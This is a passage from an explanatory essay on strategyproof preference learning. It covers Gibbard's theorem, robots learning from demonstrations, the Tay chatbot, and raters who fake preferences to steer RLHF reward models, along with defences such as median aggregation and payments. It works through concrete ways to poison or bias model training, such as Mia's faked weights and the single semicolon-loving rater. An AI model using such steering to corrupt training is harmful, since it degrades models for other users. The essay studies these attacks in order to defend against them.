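where *R*ᵢ is her reward function, τᵢ her demonstration and τ_R what the robot does afterward. In this section β is the weight on the demonstration's own consequences, and has nothing to do with how reliably people choose. Her partner was always honest. When β was above 100, the strategist also had an incentive to be honest, and the social welfare produced by the robot rose significantly.

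The threshold of 100 probably has little meaning outside this grid. To make the problem solvable, the program replaced the strategist's reward from the robot with a penalty equal to the squared distance from her target features. If a demonstration misses the target by 20 visits to one kind of square, the penalty is 400. A large β may have been necessary to offset penalties that large.

### Gibbard's theorem

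A better inference method would not solve the problem, because of a general theorem about collective decisions. In 1973, Allan Gibbard proved that every deterministic procedure with at least three possible outcomes either has a dictator, who can always get the outcome she chooses, or has a participant whose best action depends on what the others do. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), he extended this result to procedures that involve chance. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone, whatever her preferences, has an action that is at least as good for her as any other no matter what the others do. He proved that every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of unilateral procedures, in which only one person can affect the outcome, and duple procedures, in which the outcome is always one of two fixed options.

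The theorem covers elections and any other procedure in which each participant picks from a finite list and the picks determine the outcome, or the odds of each outcome. If a robot's world has finitely many situations, actions and time steps, it has finitely many trajectories, so choosing a demonstration is like filling in a ballot. Everything the robot does with the demonstrations, including inferring rewards from them, is part of the procedure for counting the ballots. The theorem therefore applies however well the robot infers rewards, provided that people care only about what it does afterward.

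The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences. Ana's and Ben's preferences are more restricted, since each has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. For groups with preferences like these, choosing the median of their ideal amounts is strategyproof. Charging each person for the harm her influence does to others can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues use neither solution, because the rewards in real tasks often have several peaks and their robot does not exchange money with the people it serves.

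They conclude that no acceptable way of learning from demonstrations is straightforward, which seems too strong. A robot could pick one person at random and do what she demonstrated. This is a mixture of unilateral procedures, and it resembles the helper that let A and B choose on alternate days. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that, among procedures based on rankings, only such random dictatorships are strategyproof and never choose an outcome when another would be better for some people and worse for nobody. But random dictatorship rules out compromise. In the watering example, the robot would pour either 2 or 6 liters, and the combined loss would be 16 either way. This is the same loss as when Ben manipulates the average, except that Ana and Ben are equally likely to bear it.

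### Lies that spoil the liar's own work

Fickinger and colleagues instead drop the assumption that people care only about what the robot does. Ben's 10 liters fall on his own vegetables, and if he cares enough about them, he will water them properly. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure collegial if people get a large enough share of their reward through their own actions. An honest demonstrator loses nothing, unlike a needy chick whose begging lowers its chance of survival.

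It is easiest to see how large β must be when the demonstration is a single action and the robot then takes a single action. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. A person who demonstrates anything other than a favorite action loses at least 1 in her own work, which counts as β. The most she can gain is *M*, if her lie moves the robot from an action worth 0 to her to one worth *M*. When β is greater than *M*, no lie can pay, whatever the others do and however the robot decides. If rewards are not whole numbers but every other action is worse than the best by at least γ, the same reasoning requires

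$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

Fickinger and colleagues state both bounds for trajectories of any length, with *M* as the largest reward for a single step, but the argument does not hold for trajectories longer than one step. Over *T* steps, the robot's behavior can be worth as much as *TM* to a demonstrator, while lying may still reduce her reward by only 1 before weighting.

The bound fails in a two-step example. Let *M* = 1 and β = 1.5, and suppose an honest demonstration is worth 2 to Ben and a dishonest one is worth 1. If Ana turns left, the robot's later behavior is worth 0 to Ben if he was honest and 2 if he lied. Honesty then gives him 1.5 × 2 + 0 = 3, and lying gives him 1.5 × 1 + 2 = 3.5. If Ana turns right, the values of the robot's behavior are swapped, and honesty is better. Ben's best demonstration therefore depends on what Ana does, even though β is greater than *M*.

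Replacing *M* with *TM* makes the bound correct for whole-number rewards when actions have predictable results. In a 40-step world, this makes the required β 40 times as high. Fractional rewards cause a further problem because two trajectories' total rewards can differ by less than any two different step rewards do. If steps can be worth 1, 0.6 or 0.3, then γ is 0.4, but a trajectory worth 1 + 0.3 is only 0.1 better than one worth 0.6 + 0.6.

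The bound also fails if there is no smallest gap at all, as when Ben can pour any amount of water. If he pours *x* liters and Ana pours 2, his total loss is

$$\beta(x-6)^2 + \left(\frac{2+x}{2}-6\right)^2$$

which is smallest at

$$x = 6 + \frac{4}{1+4\beta}$$

| β | Ben pours | Robot pours | Combined loss on shared plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 8.32 |
| 10 | 6.10 | 4.05 | 8.005 |
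| 100 | 6.01 | 4.005 | 8.00005 |

Ben never becomes completely honest, because a tiny exaggeration barely increases the loss on his own plot. Pouring 0.1 liters too much adds only 0.01β to that loss and cuts his loss on the shared plot by about 0.2. But he exaggerates less as β grows, and at β = 1 his exaggeration already does little harm.

If Ana exaggerates too, they settle at 1 and 7 liters when β = 1. The robot pours 4 liters, as it would if both were honest, so each has watered a plot badly for no benefit.

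If Ben and Ana can pour only whole liters, from 0 to 10, full honesty becomes Ben's best choice whatever Ana does, as long as β is above 2.75. The general bound would require a β above 36, because the robot could cause him a loss of up to 36 and his smallest possible lie carries a penalty of 1. The general bound is much higher because it covers every rule the robot might use, including rules that respond sharply to small changes in a demonstration, while a robot that averages responds only slightly to them.

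The July paper takes a different route, in which each person demonstrates many times before the robot acts once. The robot finds each person's most frequent action and then does whatever is most frequent among those. To mislead it, a person has to act against her preference in at least half of her *T* demonstrations. If the best action is worth at most *C* to her and beats the second best by more than ε, this costs her more than *T*ε/2 and gains her at most *C*. Lying therefore cannot pay when

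$$T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$$

With *C* = 1 and ε = 0.1, each person must give more than 20 demonstrations for one action by the robot. By the same reasoning, a robot that will act 1,000 times would need more than 20,000 demonstrations from each person. As Fickinger and colleagues note, people put more weight on their demonstrations when they give more of them, and less when the robot acts more often. Most people would want a robot that watches them for a week and then does their work for years, and the guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of robot they want.

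### Voting by doing

Making demonstrations matter reduces the number of people who have a reason to lie, even when the gap can be arbitrarily small. Fickinger and colleagues measured this reduction for a plurality vote in which three people each choose one of three actions. The robot takes the action with the most votes and breaks ties at random. Each person's utilities for the three actions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

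According to the December paper, a third of all possible utility functions are manipulable when votes have no consequences of their own, and a ninth are when β = 1. A utility function is manipulable if a person who has it would sometimes gain by not voting for her favorite. The July paper instead gives a ninth as the share that is manipulable by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating one. If a third are manipulable by announcing, then two ninths would be manipulable by demonstrating, twice as many as in the December paper.

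A short calculation supports the December figure. A person's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and she has a reason to lie only if they are split between her second and third choices. Voting for her favorite then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average because her utilities add up to 1. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which gives her a utility of *u*₂. She therefore gains by lying if *u*₂ is greater than 1/3, which is true of a third of utility functions.

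If she has to carry out the action she votes for, honesty is worth β*u*₁ + 1/3 to her, where *u*₁ is the utility of her favorite, and lying is worth β*u*₂ + *u*₂. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary vote, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. At β = 1 she would be honest, since 0.83 is more than 0.8. Someone with utilities of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15 would still lie. The share of utility functions for which lying can pay works out to

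$$\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)}$$

This share is a third at β = 0, a ninth at β = 1 and 1 in 63 at β = 10, and it never reaches zero. The share manipulable by announcing but not by demonstrating is the difference between the first two values, two ninths. The July wording appears to be a mistake.

Lying would help less often than these shares suggest. If the other two people vote at random, they split between a given person's second and third choices only two times in nine, and she also has to foresee the split.

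### Learning more than each person's favorite

Even a robot that gets honest demonstrations may choose badly, because a demonstration shows only what someone likes best. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people and three actions, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The July paper includes a proof that this problem is specific to groups. A robot that watches one person who always picks her favorite can commit to the right action and lose nothing afterward, but a robot that watches several people may commit to the wrong action and lose welfare for as long as it acts.

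The robot therefore needs to learn each person's whole ranking. Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism with *m* rounds, where *m* is the number of actions. In each round, every person chooses an action. The robot carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before, so she benefits from each of her choices only once. An action scores 1 point if she chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping early and picking an action completely at random. If it completes every round, it picks an action with probability proportional to its total score.

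People have two reasons to choose their actions in order of preference. They would rather have good things sooner, especially if the process might stop, and earlier choices get more points in the final lottery. The chance of stopping after each round is 1 − 2^(−1/*m*), which gives the robot a 50 percent chance of completing all the rounds. The main text of the July paper gives this chance as 2^(−1/*m*), which must be a slip, since with three actions the robot would then complete all the rounds less than 1 percent of the time.

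The scoring comes from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, who asked how well a rule can do if it has people's rankings but not their utilities. They measured a rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable sum of utilities and the expected sum under the rule. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distortion of their mechanism grows no faster than

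$$\sqrt{m \log m}$$

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) shows that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can improve on this result's rate of growth, and that the best possible rate without the strategyproof requirement is √*m*. For 100 actions, the two expressions are about 21 and 10, although the theorems leave constant factors open. Requiring strategyproofness therefore makes the best guarantee from a ranking rule only somewhat worse, but both guarantees are weak. With a distortion of 21, people might get less than a twentieth of the welfare they could have had.

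The mechanism can do poorly even in easy cases. If everyone has the same favorite among three actions, the robot picks it only 44 percent of the time. In the example where the middle action is best, the robot picks it 30 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it chose at random. The mechanism protects against the worst possible utilities, so it would be of little use to a robot serving people who mostly agree.

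Ebadian and colleagues also note that the scoring rule is already strategyproof when people state their rankings. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, because choosing in proportion to total score is the same as picking a person at random and then drawing an option from her ranking, with her first choice the most likely. Only one person's ranking affects each draw. A robot that can ask people for rankings therefore doesn't need the demonstrations to have consequences, so Fickinger and colleagues' mechanism is more useful for a robot that has to learn by watching.

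### Does Tay fit the model?

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from people's tweets. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues describe three problems. First, the people who trained Tay knew it was learning from them and that they could exploit this. Second, Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person, while users wanted entertainment. Third, the pranksters wanted something different from other users, and they got it by sending a great many very extreme messages.

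In the Tay story, the extreme messages are most like Ben's 10 liters. If a bot's speech is a blend of what it reads, a user who wants it to be somewhat offensive has reason to send something far more offensive. Senders also lost almost nothing by tweeting from anonymous accounts, so β was close to zero. Fickinger and colleagues argue that nothing like this would have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where being offensive has consequences.

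Tay fits the model poorly in other ways. The robot in the model infers what people want and tries to give it to them, whereas Tay copied how people talked, and Microsoft had not set it the goal of satisfying the pranksters. It also isn't clear that the pranksters misrepresented their preferences, since they wanted an offensive bot and behaved accordingly. Sending huge numbers of messages also differs from exaggeration, and a robot could counter it by giving each person equal weight, however many demonstrations she provides.

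The work-account remedy changes the model in a more important way because it penalizes people by their employer's standards instead of their own. Ben waters honestly because he would dislike the effects of overwatering his plot. An employee using a work account will avoid offensive language whether or not she likes it, and may also keep quiet about harmless tastes that her boss would find odd. A bot trained on her messages would be more polite, but it would learn less about what she wants. The proof that honesty is in the demonstrator's interest assumes that she cares about the demonstration's consequences and the robot's later actions for the same reasons, which is true of gardening but not of a reputation at work.

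### What later researchers took up

Later work on assistance games has mostly studied assistants that serve one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the game to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change over time. In both, the person and the assistant share a reward, so the person has no reason to exaggerate.

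Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, also study groups, but they assume that the robot has already inferred each person's reward accurately, up to scale. They object to maximizing the sum of people's rewards because it depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which behavior does not reveal. In their simulations, people disagreed about which of five warehouses to monitor and differed in how heavily they penalized incidents. Maximizing the sum meant almost ignoring one person. They recommend methods that depend only on how each person ranks the robot's possible policies. With these methods, a person would gain nothing by making all her preferences look stronger, though she might still gain by faking a different ranking.

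Language models that serve several users face a similar problem. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as handling conflicting instructions from a chief executive and an engineer. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflicted. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favor whoever words a request most assertively, which would reward exaggeration. They did not test this directly, because they set the users' priorities by rule instead of having the models infer them from behavior.

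The closest recent work on exaggeration concerns preferences that people report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies Gibbard's impossibility result to people who rate a language model's answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for procedures that remain strategyproof when an algorithm makes many decisions between two options, affecting many people. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that her total welfare is the sum of her utilities across the decisions.

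One of their solutions is to hold a separate vote on each decision and count only which option each person prefers. A person who claims to care ten times as much as she does still has one vote. Gibbard's theorem allows this because each vote has only two outcomes and, under their assumptions, the result of one vote does not change what anyone wants from another. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single fixed model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, so a developer would not need to pick a new dictator for each decision.

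Like taking turns, voting on each decision ignores how much people care. If 51 people slightly prefer one option and 49 would suffer badly from it, a majority vote still selects it. Fickinger and colleagues wanted their robot to weigh the strength of preferences, but this also gives demonstrators a reason to exaggerate.

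## Raters who overstate their preferences to steer a language model

Developers of language models also learn from many people at once, usually by asking them to compare answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which is a program that gives every answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model assumes that a rater picks the first with probability

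$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This is the choice formula from the first section with two options and a β of 1. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most likely.

If raters share a standard and sometimes misjudge it, this procedure averages out their mistakes. If they want different things, it combines their preferences instead, as Halpern and Micha (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A rater who understands the procedure can then try to steer the result. Ben had to overwater his own vegetables to mislead the robot, but a rater loses almost nothing by trying, because she never has to use the answer she picks.

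### Pretending to dislike warmth

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan, Debmalya Mandal and Marta Kwiatkowska, works out what a rater can gain by overstating her preferences. In their model, each of *k* raters compares the answers in *n* pairs that the developer has chosen. A rater's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. She can't change the pairs, but she can answer as if she had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average reward.

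Their first example has two raters, whom we can call Mia and Leo, and two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Mia cares only about brevity, so her weights are (1, 0), and Leo cares only about warmth, so his are (0, 1). The model can answer in style *a*, with features (1/2, 1/2), or in style *b*, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Style *a* | Style *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to Mia | 1/2 | 3/4 |
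| Worth to Leo | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 3/4 |
| Apparent worth to Mia if she fakes (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Apparent sum | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the developer chooses *a*. If Mia answers as if her weights were (1, −1), the developer chooses *b*. She gains 1/4, Leo loses 1/2, and the true sum falls from 1 to 3/4.

Faking these weights is easy. If Mia were honest, she would pick at random between two equally brief answers, even if one were a full unit warmer. To look like someone with a weight of −1 on warmth, she picks the colder answer 73 percent of the time. Leo can likewise pretend to dislike brevity. If he fakes (−1, 1), his weights cancel Mia's, and the developer has no basis for choosing either style.

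Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't prevent this manipulation. MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible. Suppose Leo's true weights are (1/2, 1/2), so that *a* is worth 1/2 to both raters, while *b* is worth 3/4 to Mia and 3/8 to Leo. MaxMin-RLHF would choose *a*. But if Mia fakes the weights (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from *a*, so the method switches to *b*. Mia is feigning need, as a well-fed chick does when it begs. Leo, who is actually the worse off under *b*, gets 3/8 instead of 1/2.

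### One rater against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the welfare a model could have produced when the training method fits separate weights for each rater and maximizes their sum. In a version with eleven raters, ten put a weight of 1 on accuracy and care about nothing else, while the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on humor. No one cares about semicolons. One style of answer has 0.99 units of accuracy, and the other has 0.1 units of humor and 0.995 units of semicolons.

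The accurate style is worth 9.9 in total, and the second style is worth 0.1, all of it to the eleventh rater. Suppose she answers as if she cared only about semicolons, with a weight of 10, the highest the method allows. The second style now seems to be worth 9.95, so the developer adopts it. She gains a tenth of a unit at the expense of the other ten raters, and total welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

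Her pretense works because the other ten raters care only mildly about accuracy. If each of them had a weight of 10, the accurate style would be worth 99 and her pretense would change nothing. So she has this much power only when strong preferences are rare among honest raters, or when honest raters don't show them.

The second condition is easy to meet because the method infers how strong a rater's preference is from how consistently the rater chooses. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 1 picks an answer with one more unit of accuracy 73 percent of the time, while a rater who gives it a weight of 10 does so more than 99.99 percent of the time. The eleventh rater can therefore fake a very strong preference for semicolons just by always picking the answer with more of them.

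### What happens when developers pool the answers

Developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons rather than fit separate weights for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this gives raters less to exploit if their preferences are weighted sums of features, the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, and it picks each option about as often as its fitted scores imply. Under these conditions, the model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a procedure that draws a rater at random for each choice and does what she would do.

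Under that procedure, no rater gains by picking an option she likes less. Pooling is strategyproof if every rater always picks the option she prefers. Real raters are inconsistent, though, and one who would honestly pick her preferred answer 73 percent of the time does better by picking it every time. She can't gain more influence than that because she gets only one vote per comparison, so she has no reason to pretend to care about details such as semicolons.

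The result is less reassuring if the developer trains the model to find the highest-scoring answer among many, instead of choosing between pairs at the learned rates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that raters can then gain by misreporting, because reward models in effect rank answers by the Borda count. This voting rule gives an option a point each time a voter prefers it to another. Suppose three raters rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z*, and two rank them *y*, *x*, *z*. The scores are 8 for *x*, 7 for *y* and 0 for *z*. If the two raters pretend to prefer *z*, which has no chance of winning, to *x*, then *x* falls to 6 and *y* wins with 7.

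### The 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, however many comparisons it collects. For example, suppose 100 raters each have a different favorite style of answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise style is worth 0.99 to everyone, for a total of 99. Gibbard's theorem implies that a strategyproof method without randomness must either always follow one rater or choose between two fixed styles. Following one rater gives a total of 1, and choosing between two fixed styles fails whenever both are bad. As the compromise's value to each rater approaches 1, the share of the best total achieved by following one rater falls toward 1/100.

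The preprint's proof has a gap for methods that use randomness. It assumes Gibbard's theorem allows only mixtures of dictators and two-option procedures, but the theorem also allows a procedure in which one rater sets the odds. A developer could draw a rater at random and flip a coin between her two favorite styles. No rater could gain by lying, and in the example the developer would pick the compromise half the time, for an average total of 50.

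The limit still holds if the compromise ranks lower on everyone's list. If each rater has 999 pet styles, each worth 1 to her alone, a strategyproof method that treats all styles alike can't give the compromise more than a 1 in 1,000 chance. The average total is then at most 1.1, and with enough styles it gets as close to 1 as one likes.

As long as no style harms anyone, a developer can always achieve the 1/*k* share with a random dictatorship, which gives every rater a 1 in *k* chance of her best outcome. If styles can do harm, this guarantee no longer holds. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that chooses at random, and prove that a random dictatorship can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. This can happen when a large majority has a faint preference and a few people have a strong preference in the opposite direction.

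Their data suggest that this case is uncommon. They fitted preferences to people's real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and language model answers, the last from 2,387 raters. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the highest possible total welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how much they cared. In the language model data they also disagreed on direction, and random dictatorship left some raters worse off than random choices would have. But pooled training also left some raters worse off than random choices, as did even the model that maximized total welfare.

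### Means, medians and what a median ignores

Robust aggregation gives up some sensitivity to how strongly people feel so that an extreme input can move the result only a little. Suppose five raters are asked how formal a model should be, and they answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The mean is 4.4 and the median is 4. If the last rater, who wants 7, says 20 instead, the mean rises to 7 but the median stays at 4. She can move the median only by answering below 4, which moves it further from what she wants. For example, if she says 0, the median becomes 3.

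A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest. This limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't always make honesty her best choice. The average is 4.33 whether the last rater says 7 or 20. But if the last rater says 7 and the rater who wants 6 says 20, the method drops the 20 and keeps the 7, which raises the average to 4.67.

A developer who goes by the median rating can't distinguish a rater with a strong need from one who feigns it, so protecting the group from exaggeration also means ignoring real needs. Suppose an option to answer in very plain language is worth 0, 0 and 10 to three raters, the last of whom struggles to read ordinary prose. The mean is 3.3 and the median is 0. If the option would inconvenience each rater by 1, adding it would still raise total welfare by 7, but a developer who goes by the median won't add it.

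The median also doesn't extend easily to rankings. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) considers procedures that merge several people's rankings into one, assuming that each person wants the result to agree with her own ranking on as many pairs of options as possible. He proves that no such procedure can treat everyone equally, respect unanimous preferences and be strategyproof if there are five or more options and an even number of people, or exactly four options and a number of people divisible by four. A computer found the base cases, and a proof checker verified the whole theorem.

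Lederer then measures how much a rater can gain by lying. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, is strategyproof for up to three options. With ten options, a rater who lies can, in the worst case, increase the number of pairs on which the result agrees with her true preferences by a factor of at least 35. A rule that orders options by the worst rank anyone gives them reduces this factor to 8.

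### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to weights instead of rankings. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit weights to each rater's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a region around each rater's fitted weights that very probably contains the weights she answered by. The region is wide for features on which her comparisons reveal little.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, and collect all the medians.
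4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the behavior with the highest score.

Suppose three raters have fitted weights of −1, 1 and 2 on warmth, each with a margin of error of 0.5. The median weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. That range is all positive, so the algorithm makes the model as warm as it can. If the margin is 1.5 instead, the median could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5. The raters might then dislike warmth on balance, so the algorithm leaves the model neutral.

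The second case also shows why the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. The rater with a weight of 1 wants a warmer model. If she answers as if her weight were 2, the lowest possible median rises to 0.5, and she gets one. The true weights add up to 2, so her exaggeration raises total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that any exaggeration still worth attempting is harmless in this way, because it only protects the direction of a real preference. This is true if the median and the mean have the same sign. If two raters have weights of 0.1 and a third has −10, exaggeration by the first two can make a neutral model warm, greatly harming the third.

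With probability at least 1 − δ, misreporting gains rater *i* no more than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the temptation. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly rater *i*'s comparisons cover the things a model might do. If she never sees two answers that differ in warmth, no amount of data will pin down her weight on it. Most guarantees for learning from fixed data require good coverage only of the best behavior. This one requires coverage of every possible behavior, because a false report could push the model toward any of them. The developer picks the pairs, so a rater can't make her own coverage worse.

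The welfare guarantee has two parts. Average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ\* measures coverage of the best behavior for the rater whose data cover it worst. The first part shrinks as raters join, and the second grows. To keep the second from growing, a developer with ten times as many raters needs about a hundred times as many comparisons from each, or a thousand times as many in total.

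The first part depends on an assumption that the paper doesn't state. The preprint's proof treats the median of a large group as close to its mean, which is true if preferences are spread evenly around the mean but not if they are lopsided. If two thirds of raters have a weight of −1 on plain language and one third have 10, the median is −1 and the mean is 2.67, however many raters there are and however much data they provide. Using the mean would lead the algorithm to make the model's language as plain as it could, while using the median pushes it away from plain language.

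### When the options don't form a box

The guarantees also require what Kleine Buening and colleagues call a hyperrectangle assumption, that the combinations of features a model can achieve form a box. For example, any level of warmth must be possible with any level of brevity. The algorithm can then choose the level of each feature separately. With enough data, only the sign of each median matters, so the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It avoids the 1/*k* limit for the same reason that separate votes on each decision avoid Gibbard's theorem.

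Real answers involve trade-offs, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. In Mia and Leo's example, the model had only two styles to choose from, and these do not form a box. The median stops being strategyproof in such cases, as three raters with the same two styles can show:

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Worth of *a* | Worth of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
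| Rater 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Median weights | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Median weights if rater 1 hides her taste for warmth | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

With honest answers, the median weights favor *a*. Rater 1 slightly prefers *b*, and she gets it by answering as if she didn't care about warmth. She gains 0.5, but total welfare falls from 17.5 to 15.75. Using the median keeps her from gaining by exaggeration, but she can still gain by pretending to be indifferent.

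### Charging raters for their influence

An older solution from economics is to make each person pay for the loss her participation causes others. This is called a VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. If Mia is honest in the original example, the developer picks *a*, the style Leo would have got without her, and she owes nothing. If she fakes (1, −1), Leo loses 1/2, so she owes 1/2, which is more than the 1/4 she gains. Lying no longer benefits her, and the developer can keep maximizing total welfare instead of using a median.

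But honest raters sometimes have to pay too. Without Leo, the developer would have picked *b* for Mia. Leo's honest answers reduce Mia's reward by 1/4, so he owes 1/4. The scheme also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Raters normally expect a developer to pay them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment rules are often impractical.

Payments make more sense when the participants are customers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies a company that sells a fine-tuning service to several groups, who each submit a reward model and share the resulting language model. In its experiments with language models, a group could benefit from misreporting its preferences, but the proposed payments made truthful reporting the better choice.

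Other payments reward raters for informative answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so they work even when nobody can check the right answer. Such payments make faking more expensive, but to deter it they must exceed what a rater hopes to gain from a different model. A few cents per comparison may not deter someone who wants to change a model that millions of people use.

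Most work on paying raters addresses carelessness, not exaggeration. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that raters mean no harm but will answer at random to save effort unless someone monitors them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes mixing in questions that reveal how careful a rater is. These checks wouldn't catch Mia, because she reads every response closely, and the question of whether a response is too warm has no correct answer to test her against.

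A developer who collects feedback over time could adjust raters' influence instead of their pay. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) criticizes simple averaging and gives more weight to raters who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that it assumes raters care only about the estimated reward, whereas real raters would care about how the finished model behaves.

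### Liars, vandals and honest minorities

Other methods defend against corrupted comparisons, whatever caused them. Some assume that an adversary has altered a small fraction of the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) addresses flipped preferences with a method that made reward models more robust to several kinds of disturbance in robot control and text generation. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect comparisons that look mislabeled. Fujisawa and colleagues found many in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and removing them improved several training methods.

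These methods cover some cases that strategyproofness does not, such as a vandal who wants to spoil the model but gains nothing from it. They also limit what a few strategic raters can do. But they don't give raters a reason to be honest, and they need most of the data to be clean. If every rater distorts her answers a little, there is no clean majority to compare them with.

Filters for flipped labels can also treat disagreement as error. If 5 percent of raters want plain language and everyone else prefers elaborate prose, the minority's picks will look like flipped labels, and a filter that removes those labels will remove their preferences too. Mia's false answers might pass the same filter if enough other people really do dislike warm replies.

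### Do people do this?

There is good evidence that people change their behavior when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People who knew their responses would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, and so gave up real money. Raters don't have to give up money to overstate their preferences to a language model.

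It's less clear that the participants were being strategic. The researchers didn't ask about motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU, Kool suggests the situation may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The behavior also continued after the training ended, which fits habit better than strategy.

In a follow-up, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI for future players, and most skipped the explanation of how this would work. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, while those who skipped it behaved like people who didn't know about the training. People who choose to read the explanation may already care more about fairness, which could account for part of the difference. Even those who read it don't fit the definition of manipulation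 well, because the AI would face other people and they had little to gain from training it.

People also adjust to what they think a system rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them, because they expect it to value analytical traits. They do this for their own benefit, as did the music listeners Cen and colleagues studied. The listeners who adjusted their behavior included older participants and less active users.

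None of these experiments observed paid raters trying to shift a language model toward their own tastes. One rater among thousands has little incentive to try, because she barely affects a reward model trained on everyone's ratings and may never use the product. The incentive is stronger for organized groups, for customers who share a model, and for users whose clicks are used in training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users' ordinary feedback can change how a model behaves toward other people.

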